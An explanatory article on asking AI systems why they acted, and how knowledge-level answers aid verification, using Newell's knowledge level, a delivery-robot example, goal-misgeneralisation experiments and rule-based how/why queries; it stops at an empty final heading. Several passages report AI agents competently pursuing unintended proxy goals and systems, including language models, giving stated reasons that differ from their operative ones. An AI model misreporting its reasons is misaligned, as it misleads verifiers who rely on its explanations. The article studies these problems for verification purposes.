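# Asking an AI system why it chose an action: what the answers can contribute to verification

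## Background: verification, agents, and description by beliefs and goals

A knowledge-level explanation describes why an AI system did something in terms of its beliefs, goals and preferences, without mentioning its code or circuitry. People explain each other's actions this way, as in "she took the side road because she thought the bridge was closed." Engineers who certify autonomous systems, which choose their actions without a person directing each step, have reason to want such explanations from them. A record of what a system did shows whether it behaved acceptably on that occasion, and an explanation of why, if true, also gives evidence about how it will behave on other occasions.

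A system can state a reason that played no part in producing its action, and even a true reason for one action does not prove that the system will always act for acceptable reasons. The subject draws on software verification and on a theory of how to describe intelligent systems, which the American computer scientist Allen Newell put forward in *The Knowledge Level* (1980).

An office delivery robot is a common teaching example in the field. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Prototypical Applications*, describes a wheeled robot that carries parcels and coffee around a floor with four laboratories and many offices. It can push doors but not pull them, and the floor has a stairway that could be a hazard to it. Suppose such a robot has a parcel for the laboratory at the far end of the floor, and two corridors lead there. The north corridor is 30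 metres long and runs past the stairway, while the south corridor is 50 metres long and has no stairs nearby. The robot takes the south corridor.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones. Suppose the robot's owners require it to deliver every parcel and never to pass the stairway while another route is open. A verifier checks whether the robot obeys both requirements, while someone validating the robot checks whether the stairway rule is a good one. It might not be if the south corridor is full of people at noon and the robot is more dangerous there than beside the stairs. In that case, the robot could pass verification and still fail validation.

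Verification methods differ in how much of a system's possible behaviour they cover. In *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, Menzies and Pecheur (2004) arrange them by strength and note that the stronger ones generally take more expertise. In testing, engineers run the system through chosen scenarios and compare each output with the expected one. A pass shows only that the system behaved correctly in those scenarios. In run-time monitoring, a second program checks the events of a run, either live or from a trace (a record of the system's steps), against properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". This covers only the runs that happen, although some monitors also detect patterns that would cause trouble under different timing. Static analysis examines the source code without running it. It can guarantee that particular lines are free of particular faults,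 such as reading past the end of an array, but it tends to produce many false alarms. In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of the system, or more often of a simplified model of it, for a violation of a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds throughout the model. If it finds one, the engineer gets the exact sequence of steps that leads to the failure. However, the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Theorem proving produces a logical proof that can cover a design in full generality, but a specialist has to guide it, and in 2004 Menzies and Pecheur still found it mostly in academic studies of small designs.

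The difference in coverage had consequences for Remote Agent, the software that flew NASA's Deep Space One probe for a short period in 1999 without help from the ground. Menzies and Pecheur count about 610 documented tests before launch. In flight the software froze: two threads running at the same time had fallen into a deadlock, under a combination of timings that never came up in testing. Two years earlier a NASA team had applied a model checker to parts of the same module and found five concurrency faults, which the developers fixed. The deadlock in flight came from another part of the module, which that check had not covered, and was of the same nature as one of the five. The checking itself had taken less than a week. Building a model small enough for the checker had taken about a month and a half of work. (Controllers restarted Remote Agent two days later and it met all its objectives.)

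Even a completed search proves something only about the model, and the real machine may differ from the model. *Designing Agents*, a section of the 2023 edition of the same textbook, gives the delivery robot a map of rooms, corridors, doors and obstacles that leaves out wheel slippage, the robot's size and the weight of the parcels, and warns that a proof is "only as good as the model". A model checker working on that map could establish that the robot never chooses the north corridor while the south one is open, but not where a heavily loaded robot would end up when it takes a corner on a wet floor.

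All of these methods compare a system's actual or possible behaviour with a requirement, and they apply equally well to a lift controller and to a robot that plans. To ask about a system's reasons, a verifier needs a vocabulary for attributing reasons to machines.

### Agents, options, actions and queries

*Agents Situated in Environments*, another section of the textbook, defines an agent as something that combines perception, reasoning and acting. An action is anything the agent does, described at whatever level of detail is convenient, such as turning a wheel by ten degrees or taking the south corridor. An option is an action open to the agent at the moment of choice. The robot had two options at the junction and took one of them.

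Whoever describes the situation decides how finely to divide the options, and that decision limits what one can later ask. The robot could also have waited at the junction or called a person to carry the parcel. If its program never represents waiting as an option, the most anyone can truthfully say about why the robot did not wait is that it never compared waiting with its other options.

An agent like the textbook's robot bases its choice on prior knowledge from its designer, such as a map; its past experience; current readings from cameras, sonar and touch sensors; its goals; and preferences that settle trade-offs, for example between speed and safety.

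A query is a question that someone asks the system. Some queries are about machinery, such as the voltage at the left motor. A knowledge-level query is about an action and calls for an answer in terms of beliefs, goals and preferences. For example, someone might ask a robot, "Why did you take the south corridor rather than the north one?" A suitable answer would be that the north corridor passes the stairway and that the robot prefers a longer route away from stairs to a shorter one beside them.

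### Newell's knowledge level

Newell gave *The Knowledge Level* in August 1980 as the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it as Newell (1982). He began with the way computer engineers describe the same machine as a set of electronic devices, as circuits, as logic, or as a program. Each level has its own medium (voltages at one, bits at another, symbolic expressions at the program level), its own components and its own law of behaviour, and a person can work at one level while knowing almost nothing about the one beneath. Newell called the level of programs and data structures the symbol level, and proposed that another level lies directly above it.

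At this knowledge level the system is an agent. Its components are goals, actions and a body with which it acts on its surroundings, and the medium it processes is knowledge. The agent has no further structure at this level. How it stores what it knows, how much it can store and how quickly it finds a given item belong to the symbol level. Newell also uses "knowledge" more broadly than philosophers, who usually reserve the word for beliefs that are true and justified. AI researchers, he observed, take all knowledge to be liable to error. If the robot's map shows a stairway that the builders removed last year, the stairway is still part of its knowledge in Newell's sense. "Belief" is the safer English word, and most later writing on agents uses it.

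The principle of rationality connects the components. According to this principle, an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals selects that action. The principle relates what the agent knows and wants to what it does, without specifying a mechanism. Newell compares it to the principle of least time in optics, which relates the two ends of a light ray to its path without describing any process in between.

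Taken alone, the principle does not settle the robot's choice, and the additions that Newell made to it show what else has to go into an explanation. Write A(g) for the set of actions that the agent knows will lead to goal g. For the goal of getting the parcel to the laboratory, both corridors will do:

A(parcel) = {north, south}

Newell's rule for this case is that the agent selects both, in the sense that both remain candidates. Nothing in the principle favours the better of two adequate means. Now add the goal of keeping clear of the stairs, for which A(clear) = {south}. A second rule holds that achieving two goals together is better than achieving either alone, so the candidates become the intersection of the two sets:

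A(parcel) ∩ A(clear) = {north, south} ∩ {south} = {south}

The choice now follows. But suppose that the robot also has the goal of taking the shortest route, so that A(short) = {north}. The intersection of all three sets is empty, and the agent's beliefs and goals no longer pick out an action. Newell's remedy was to admit preferences between goals, by which he meant preferences for one state of affairs over another that do not derive from some higher goal that both would serve. A robot that prefers being clear of the stairs to saving 20 metres goes south. So an explanation that lists only the robot's beliefs and goals would, in this case, be compatible with either corridor, and the preference has to appear in it. (Newell held that no series of such additions determines every choice.)

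He defines knowledge in terms of behaviour, as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields what the agent does. An observer who knows the agent's goals and sees the same surroundings can predict its actions without a model of its program, by asking what he would do in its place. For example, a secretary who has watched the robot for a week and knows that it keeps away from stairs can say which way it will turn.

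Knowledge in this sense is therefore a capacity and need not be a stored sentence. Newell's example is a chess program that "can't avoid the tie, because it doesn't know about repetition of positions". Programmers who say this mean that the program's current procedures, however long they ran on its current data, would never find the move that avoids the tie. This is a strong claim, and it is false if any position ever leads the program to make that move.

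### The robot's choice at each level

Described at the knowledge level, the robot at the junction had the goal of getting the parcel to the laboratory. It believed that both corridors led there and that the north one passed the stairway. It preferred a longer route away from stairs to a shorter one beside them. It therefore took the south corridor.

We might describe the same event at the symbol level as follows. The program stores the map as a graph in which each corridor is an edge labeled with its length. The south corridor's length is 50. The north corridor's is 30, but it is flagged for stairs, and the program adds a penalty of 40 to any edge with that flag, for a total of 70. A shortest-path routine compares 70 with 50 and returns a list of waypoints along the south corridor, and the motor controller converts the waypoints into wheel speeds.

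Both descriptions are true of the same event. Newell paired each element of the knowledge level with something at the symbol level, and there is an example of each pair in the robot.

| Knowledge level | Symbol level | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The total symbol system | All of the robot's software |
| Actions | Symbol systems with devices that link them to the outside world | The motor controller and what it drives |
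| Knowledge | Data structures plus the processes that use them | The graph of corridors and the routines that read it |
| Goals | Further data structures and processes, which specify a desired state | The delivery order, and the penalty on stairs |
| Principle of rationality | The total problem-solving process | The shortest-path search |

Knowledge corresponds to data together with the processes that use it, because a data structure does nothing by itself. If no routine read the stairs flag, the robot would have a record of the stairway but would not, in Newell's sense, know about it.

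A different programmer might have left out the penalty and written a rule that excludes every corridor with stairs before comparing lengths. This second program has little in common with the first at the symbol level, but the knowledge-level description of the choice at the junction is identical for both. The knowledge level is attractive because it lets us discuss the robot's reasons without considering who wrote its program or how.

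The two programs do behave differently in other cases. If the south corridor were 80 metres long, the first program would compare 70 with 80 and send the robot past the stairs, while the second would still send it south. The first program treats passing the stairs as equivalent to 40 extra metres, but the second avoids them however long the detour. This is a difference in preference, so a fuller knowledge-level answer could state it. The short answer, "I prefer a route clear of stairs", fits both robots, and a verifier who took it as a promise always to avoid stairs would be wrong about the first.

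Knowledge engineers also used "knowledge level" in a narrower sense, to refer to libraries of reusable problem-solving methods such as diagnosis and planning. Menzies and Pecheur use it this way.

### The intentional stance

Newell's proposal resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newell thought that both accounts covered exactly the same class of systems and gave rationality the same role, but he disagreed with Dennett about where the beliefs are. In the papers of Dennett's that Newell had seen, the stance belongs wholly to the observer. Newell claimed that the knowledge level exists in the machine, as much as its circuits or its program do.

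Newell distinguished levels from mere abstractions. Any object can be described by its mass alone, ignoring its colour and shape, but only circuits of a special kind can be described as logic circuits. Finding that a machine has a logic level therefore reveals something about the machine. Newell held that the same is true of the knowledge level, since only some systems behave as the principle of rationality requires. He offered this as a hypothesis that might turn out "dead wrong", and he granted that the knowledge level differs from the others in several ways, including that no single physical structure in the machine is the knowledge. The comparison with circuits is weakest at that point. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* is closer to Dennett here. It treats whether an agent has preferences at all as a modelling assumption, so a dog may count as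 having them for one application and not for another.

The dispute affects what a verifier can check. If beliefs exist only in the observer's way of predicting, then checking whether the robot "really" believed that the north corridor passes the stairs means checking whether attributing that belief predicts its movements well. If Newell is right, something in the machine realises the belief, and a verifier can look for it. The dispute makes little practical difference for the delivery robot, because its programmer put a stairs flag on the map and anyone can inspect it. It matters more for a system whose internal representations no programmer designed.

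### Describing an agent and asking it

In Newell's account, an observer describes the agent's beliefs and goals. Answering a query requires more of the agent, because it must describe them itself. Newell remarked in a footnote that his principle was not meant to address the philosophical view that a rational being must be able to give reasons for what it does. The robot with the shortest-path routine has beliefs and a preference in his sense, but no means of reporting them. To answer a query, it would also need a representation of its own beliefs, goals and preferences, and a routine that turns this representation into a reply. Newell made the corresponding point about a program that has to talk about what it does not know, writing that it "must model itself".

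When the machinery that answers is separate from the machinery that chooses, the two can disagree. For example, an answering routine might cite the stairway whenever the robot has gone south. This answer is usually right, but if the robot goes south one day because someone has locked the north corridor, the routine will still cite the stairway. The stated reason, which the system gives when asked, then differs from the operative reason, which produced the action. A listener who knows the floor plan would have no reason to suspect this. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, therefore ask that an explanation and the process that generates it also be open to verification, so that neither can hide the true reasons.

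Dazeley and colleagues use the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They list sensible-sounding replies that a car might give after such a collision: that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, that it believed the person was giving way, or that it believed it had the right of way. But according to the preliminary findings they cite in a footnote, the car's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and determined, 1.3 seconds before it, that emergency braking was necessary, but emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled. By the principle of rationality, a car with that belief and the goal of avoiding collisions would have braked. This car failed to brake because of how people had configured it, and none of the imagined replies mentions this.

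Anyone who wants to use such answers as evidence therefore has to work out what a knowledge-level answer adds to a verifier's record of behaviour, and what it cannot contain even when it is entirely true.

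## Why a verifier asks for reasons as well as behaviour

Engineers who check ordinary software ask what it does and when it does it. The computer scientists Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argued that when software makes its own decisions, it is often vital to know "why the software chooses to do it" as well. They called a decision-making program a rational agent if it has explicit reasons for its choices and can explain them if necessary. They noted that systems that run on neural networks can also act by themselves, but that the reasons for their actions are often opaque. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Luke Muehlhauser (2014) asked Fisher about this claim for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI.

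The argument behind the claim has five steps:

1. The system chooses its own actions, so nobody has settled in advance what it will do in each situation.
2. Tests cover only a small part of the situations that it will meet.
3. Different reasons can produce the same behaviour in every tested situation.
4. Those reasons can lead to different actions in situations that nobody tested.
5. A verifier who learns which reason produced the tested behaviour therefore learns something about the untested situations that the test results do not contain.

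### Two robots at a crossing

In a constructed example, two delivery robots drive along a street with a crossing where pedestrians can press a button to switch on a warning lamp. Robot A stops when it believes a person is on the crossing, and Robot B stops when it believes the lamp is on. During the tests, a staff member plays the pedestrian and always presses the button before crossing, because the safety instructions require it.

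| Person on the crossing | Lamp on | In the tests | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| No | No | Yes | Drives on | Drives on |
| Yes | No | No | Stops | Drives on |
| No | Yes | No | Drives on | Stops |

The two robots have identical test records, but when a child runs onto the crossing without pressing the button, Robot A stops and Robot B does not. True answers to the question "Why did you stop?" would reveal this difference at once, whereas a thousand more tests under the same instructions would not.

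Two other rules would also pass the tests. A rule for this crossing assigns "stop" or "drive on" to each of four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The tests fix the action in two situations, which leaves 2² = 4 rules. Two are A's and B's. The others are those of Robot C, which stops if there is a person or a lit lamp, and Robot D, which stops only if there are both. A and C are safe for pedestrians, but B and D will hit anyone who forgets to press the button.

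Robot D also shows how a true answer can mislead. If asked why it stopped, D can truthfully reply that it believed a person was on the crossing. That belief was an operative reason, since D would have driven on without it. But the lamp was an operative reason too, and a verifier who hears only about the person will mistake D for A. So the answer has to include every consideration the action depended on.

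### Testing the premises

Systems vary in how much they choose for themselves. An engineer can list every button on a lift and what the lift will do when someone presses it, so the answer to why it did something is what its designer specified. Fisher and his co-authors had in mind a machine with a separate decision-making program on top of its control systems, such as an unmanned aircraft in which the autopilot flies the route and another component picks the destination. Muehlhauser asked how common this design was, and Fisher said he had only anecdotal information, but engineers in the aerospace and automotive industries had given him the impression that its use was growing. A verifier has just as much reason to ask why a machine without such a component acted as it did, but no obvious place to look for the answer.

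Tests cover few of the situations an autonomous system could face. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, holds that normal testing "cannot possibly" cover every decision context. The system's decisions depend on how it interprets its sensors, models its surroundings and weighs its goals. Some systems also keep changing their own logic after delivery, so the tests they have passed may go out of date. If a robot's choice depends on two yes-or-no facts, there are four possible situations, but with 30 such facts there are 2³⁰, or more than a billion.

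Researchers have also produced agents that resemble Robot B. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents in a grid game where apples earn a reward and shields earn nothing but protect against monsters. One agent trained only on episodes of 25 steps, in which it hardly ever met a grid without monsters. An agent could do well in these episodes whether it always preferred shields to apples or, as the trainers intended, preferred them only while monsters were present. In episodes of 200 steps, this agent collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It did shift somewhat towards apples, so its goal lay between the two candidates. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had therefore seen grids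 without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates informative tests from uninformative ones. In "distinguishing" levels of a game, the intended goal and a proxy for it call for different behaviour, while in the other levels they call for the same behaviour. In two environments where the goal is to reach a piece of cheese, every training method produced policies that scored well on the non-distinguishing levels, but on the distinguishing levels some of these policies did badly by the intended goal and well by the proxy.

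*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) cautions that nobody can yet demonstrate conclusively that the agents in these games have learned a goal, and that failures on test data very unlike the training data are not evidence about more realistic settings. But the verifier's argument needs only the weaker claim that an action may depend on something that happened to accompany the right behaviour in the tests, whether or not the agent has learned a goal.

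Rich Caruana and his colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, designed so that a person could inspect the effect of each factor separately. It was highly accurate on test data, but it had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers concluded that asthma patients probably did better because doctors treated their lung problems promptly and aggressively. The model would therefore have underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not received such treatment. Its accuracy did not reveal this problem, which people found by looking at what its predictions depended on.

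Different reasons do not always lead to different actions, though. If a pressure plate switched on the lamp whenever anyone stepped onto the crossing, Robots A and B would always act the same way there. The verifier could ignore the difference in their reasons as long as the plate worked and the robots stayed on that street.

### Transparency and its limits

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) collected earlier statements of the idea that reasons are evidence of reliability. Fox and Das, for example, demanded in 2000 that designers ask not only whether their systems work but also "do they work for good reasons?" Muehlhauser summed up a common view that testing a system only by its inputs and outputs gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and that a system people can inspect allows further checks. Many of the most capable AI methods are also among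 the hardest to inspect. He quoted Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that specialists in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on all possible inputs.

Muehlhauser had doubts about this view. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether this would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He pointed out that one can at least ask the network what it believes about something, which is not always possible with the rules. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

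He asked Fisher about scale the following year. Fisher replied that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but that the methods of proof do not scale so well. His remedy was to keep the rational agent as small as possible, and he hoped that 1,000 or even 100 rules might do the work of 100,000 nodes. For instance, separate modules below the agent would do the planning, and the agent would only choose between their plans. The agent could then explain why it preferred one plan to another, but not why the best plan was never offered, because that reason would lie in a planning module that cannot explain its output.

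### Accidental and deliberate danger

Suppose one of these robots drives onto the crossing and hits someone. It may have believed the crossing was empty because low sun had dazzled its camera. Or it may have believed a person was there and driven on because it valued punctuality more than the person's safety. A video of the accident could look the same in both cases.

Fisher and his co-authors treat this difference as central to safety. They aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, using logical formulas about its beliefs and intentions. They take this approach partly for a practical reason. Nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what every action will lead to, but checking what an agent chooses given its beliefs is a much smaller task. They also appeal to the way we judge people. We say that a driver acted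 safely if she considered all the information she had and competently made the safest choice she could see, even if one of her beliefs turned out to be false.

An agent can meet this requirement and still be dangerous if it lacks the relevant beliefs. A robot without a camera never believes that anyone is on the crossing, so it can hit someone without knowingly doing so. Robot B passes for much the same reason, because it forms beliefs about the lamp and none about people. A proof that the agent never knowingly chooses danger therefore has to be paired with an analysis of how accurate and reliable its beliefs are. Fisher and his co-authors ask for that analysis too, but leave it to other methods. The verifier should also check that the agent forms the beliefs that safety depends on.

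### Finding the fault

After an accident, a knowledge-level answer can help engineers work out which fault to repair. The robot may have had a false belief about the crossing, or a true belief but the wrong goals or preferences. Its program may have given it only the options "drive on" and "stop at the line", so it never considered braking hard once it was past the line. Or its beliefs, preferences and options may all have been correct, but an error in the selection routine returned the wrong option.

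*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in a new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal there. Someone trying to fix a system risks wasting work if they mistake one problem for the other. A better model of how the world responds to actions would probably help the incompetent system, but improvements like this may be useless or harmful if the goal is wrong. For example, if a robot has wrongly learned to stop for lamps, a better lamp detector would make it stop for them more reliably.

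Several faults can also combine, as they did in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, which Dazeley and colleagues discuss. The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to the final report by the NTSB, the American accident investigators, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only in the last second or so, Smart Cities Dive reported.

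For most of the time between detection and impact, the true answer to "Why did you not brake?" would have been that the car had not predicted that anyone was about to cross its path. That answer would lead an engineer to the software that predicts movement, and from there to a design that made no allowance for people who cross outside crosswalks. In the last second, the answer would have been different, because the car had recognised the danger but emergency braking was not enabled, according to the preliminary findings that Dazeley and colleagues cite. Repairing only the predictions would have left that second fault in place.

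### The comparison with a human pilot

Before an aircraft can enter service, its maker has to convince a regulator that it is safe. Fisher and his co-authors point out that such arguments usually assume that the pilot, given adequate information and controls, will try to keep the aircraft safe. European and American rules for large aeroplanes reflect this assumption. Both require flight-deck equipment to help the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. The European rule, in a paragraph that follows EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, adds "assuming the flight crew is acting in good faith". The American rule, the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, excludes errors that come from malicious intent or reckless disregard for safety.

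On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus with 150 people on board intentionally set the autopilot to descend until the aircraft hit the ground, according to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. The authorities had no direct way to examine his intentions beforehand. They had his medical certificate, which doctors had revalidated or renewed every year. According to the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the certificate had included a waiver since 2009 because of an earlier severe depressive episode, and a relapse would have invalidated the waiver.

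If a program takes over the pilot's decisions, the verifier no longer has to assume good intentions. He can examine the program's goals and preferences and check whether it ever selects an option it believes is dangerous. This is possible when a programmer has written the goals explicitly into the program, but nobody can read a trained neural network's goals off its code in this way. Good faith is also harder to justify assuming for a network than for a pilot, because regulators have long experience of how pilots behave.

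### Outcomes and false reports

One might object that only outcomes harm people. A robot with a dazzled camera injures a pedestrian just as badly as one that did not care, so a regulator should count collisions and ignore reasons. Statistics lend this some support. If a robot makes 3,000 crossings without a collision, and its future crossings come from the same mix of situations, then we can find the collision rate p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

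(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

The regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand without knowing the robot's reasons. But Robot B would get the same figure as Robot A if everybody in those 3,000 crossings pressed the button. The calculation depends on the mix of situations staying the same, and the regulator has to know what a robot responds to before judging which changes matter. Robot B, for example, is unaffected by new paint on the road but becomes dangerous if a lamp breaks. So the verifier can agree that only outcomes matter and still want reasons as evidence about future outcomes.

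A more troublesome objection is that the report may be false. Suppose that a verifier has one of the two robots and thinks it equally likely to be A or B. The test results leave the odds where they were, because both robots would have produced them. Suppose also that A, when someone asks why it stopped, cites the person 95 per cent of the time, and that B does so 30 per cent of the time and otherwise cites the lamp. If the robot cites the person, the probability that it is A rises to

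0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76

If B cites the person as often as A does, the probability stays at 0.5 and the answer provides no evidence. This could easily happen if the developers rewarded both robots for answers that sound responsible. An answer is evidence only to the extent that a system acting for a different reason would have answered differently. Experiments have shown that language models sometimes fail this condition.

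The best reply is to treat the answer as a hypothesis and test it. If the robot says that it stopped for the person, the verifier can put a person, or preferably a dummy, on the crossing without pressing the button. That single run distinguishes A from B. Without the answer, the verifier might not have thought of this run, since the test record links stopping to the lamp no more closely than to the weather. This works best for considerations that the verifier can easily vary one at a time.

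### Fok and Weld on verifiability

Even a true explanation is useless if its reader cannot do anything with it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is the usual situation when an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision. In their view an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommendation is correct. (By "verify" they mean checking a single answer, which is narrower than checking a system against its requirements.)

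When an AI system says that a maze has a path to the exit, a person can either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system also highlights the path, she can check it in a few seconds by following it with a finger, and she only has to solve the maze herself when the path is wrong. Most explanations do not make an answer this easy to check. A program that judges whether a film review is positive may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the judgement is right.

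Fok and Weld review 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. They judge that in 24 of these the explanation did not let the person check the answer. In 21 of the 24, the team did not do better than both the person alone and the system alone. In the other three it did, but it did just as well when people saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. In the remaining five results the person could check the answer, and the team did better than either member every time. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five positive cases and on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations were checkable.

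Explanations can also make people too trusting. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone led people to rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. A verifier who stops testing after hearing a sensible reason would be making the same mistake.

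However, Fok and Weld restrict their claim to single decisions. They allow that faithful explanations may well help people to debug a system or to predict whether its reasoning will carry over to new cases, which is what a verifier wants to know. The person with the maze does not need the highlighted path to show how the system reached its answer, because a path that some other routine drew afterwards is just as easy to follow. But a verifier could not use that path to predict how the system will handle the next maze.

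Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the claim even for single decisions. They agree that explanations have a poor record in general, and cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement. But they argue that an explanation can help people use information they already have better, even when it does not let them check the answer. They reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, although such highlights do not prove that a review is fake. Random highlights raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may have had little to do with what the explanation revealed. The result is also compatible with Fok and Weld's table, since a person can improve with an explanation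 and still do no better than the system alone.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the system's input and output gains nothing from an explanation derived only from those two. Human readers are not ideal reasoners, so explanations may still help them. A true explanation can also give a verifier information that the input and output do not contain. Robots A and B receive the same input at the crossing and produce the same output, but their true explanations differ, so those explanations must contain further information about the robots.

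The same paper includes a small audit of this kind. Guo and colleagues trained two language classifiers, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and asked a judge to tell which was which from the internal features that had mattered most to a classifier's output. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge would need. The actual judge, a language model standing in for a person, left most of that information unused. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by only 2 percentage points with three and 4 points with five.

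## Asking a rule-based system how, why and why not

A system whose knowledge consists of explicit rules can explain a conclusion by displaying the rules that led to it. David Poole and Alan Mackworth illustrate this with the electrical wiring of a house. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a section in the second edition of their textbook, introduces three queries. A user can enter "how" to ask how the system proved an answer, "why" to ask why it has asked the user a question, and "whynot" to ask why it failed to prove something.

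Current enters the house from outside, passes through a circuit breaker and reaches two lights, l1 and l2, by way of wires and switches. The system's knowledge base is a list of facts and rules about this wiring. For example, the fact ok_cb1 means that circuit breaker cb1 works, and one of the rules is

live_w4 ← live_w3 ∧ up_s3

This means that wire w4 is live if wire w3 is live and switch s3 is up. Each statement, such as live_w3, is an atom. The atom before the arrow is the head of the rule, and the atoms after it are the body. The people who write and read the rules give the atoms their meanings. In a comment in *CILog code for the electrical environment*, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998) explain that a wire is live if current would flow through it once grounded, but the program only matches symbols.

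The system answers a query by working backwards. It looks for a rule whose head is the query, tries to prove each atom in that rule's body the same way, and stops when it reaches facts.

### Following a conclusion down to facts

Suppose a user asks whether l2 is lit and the system answers yes. The user can then type "how" to see the top rule of the proof. The atoms in its body have numbers, so "how 2" asks how the system proved the second one. *How Did the System Prove a Goal?*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, follows one branch of this proof:

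| Atom the user asks about | What the system displays | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| lit_l2 | lit_l2 ← light_l2 ∧ live_l2 ∧ ok_l2 | l2 is lit if it is a light, has current and works |
| live_l2 | live_l2 ← live_w4 | l2 has current if wire w4 is live |
| live_w4 | live_w4 ← live_w3 ∧ up_s3 | w4 is live if w3 is live and switch s3 is up |
| live_w3 | live_w3 ← live_w5 ∧ ok_cb1 | w3 is live if w5 is live and breaker cb1 works |
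| ok_cb1 | A message that ok_cb1 is given | Someone told the system that the breaker works |

A verifier can use the same query to find a wrong rule. In an example from *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, part of the 2023 edition, the system has a rule that wire w1 is live if w3 is live and switch s3 is up. The rule should have mentioned switch s1. As a result, the system concludes that light l1 is lit when it is off.

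The verifier asks how and compares each atom in the reply with the house. Light l1 is a light and it works, but it has no current, so live_l1 is false. The system proved live_l1 from live_w0, which is also false. It proved live_w0 from up_s2, which is true, and live_w1, which is false. It proved live_w1 from live_w3 and up_s3. Both are true, but w1 is not live, so this rule must be wrong. The verifier has read four rules and made eight yes-or-no judgements about the house.

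This search always finds an error if the proof procedure is sound, meaning that it only draws conclusions that follow from the knowledge base. A false conclusion must then come from a false rule or fact. At each step, either some atom in the rule's body is false and the verifier moves down to it, or all the atoms are true and the rule itself is false. The proof is finite, so the search ends.

However, nobody starts this search until the system gives a wrong answer. If switches s1 and s3 both happened to be up, the faulty rule would give the right answer about w1 for the wrong reason, much as Robot B stopped at the crossing because of the lamp, and testing the light would not reveal the mistake. An electrician who asked "how" anyway would see s3 in the rule and could recognise the mistake, because s3 controls the other light.

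### Why the system asks a question

Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in their lecture slides that users of a rule-based system often do not know what information it needs or what vocabulary it uses. The system may therefore ask the user whether certain atoms, called askable atoms, are true when it reaches them in a proof.

In the textbook's example, a user asks whether l1 is lit, and the system asks whether switch s1 is up. The user replies "why", and the system displays the rule it is trying to use, that w1 is live if w3 is live and s1 is up. If the user asks "why" again, the system displays the rule for which it needs to know about w1. Each further "why" moves up one rule, through w0 and the current at l1, to the rule for lit_l1. If the user asks "why" after that, the system replies, "Because that is what you asked me!"

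When the system asks the user a question, it is taking an action. The user can ask "why" to see the goals that the question serves, and "how" to see the beliefs that support a conclusion. She may need both. For example, she may accept that the system has reason to find out whether w1 is live, but doubt that w3 is live. If w3 is not live, asking about s1 is pointless, so she can ask how the system proved live_w3.

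According to the textbook, an irrelevant question from the system is usually a symptom of a deeper problem. With the faulty rule, a system that treats switch positions as askable would prompt the user for the position of s3 when asked about l1. An electrician who finds this odd can type "why", and the first reply will be the faulty rule, so she can find the mistake before it has produced a false conclusion.

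### Conclusions the system cannot prove

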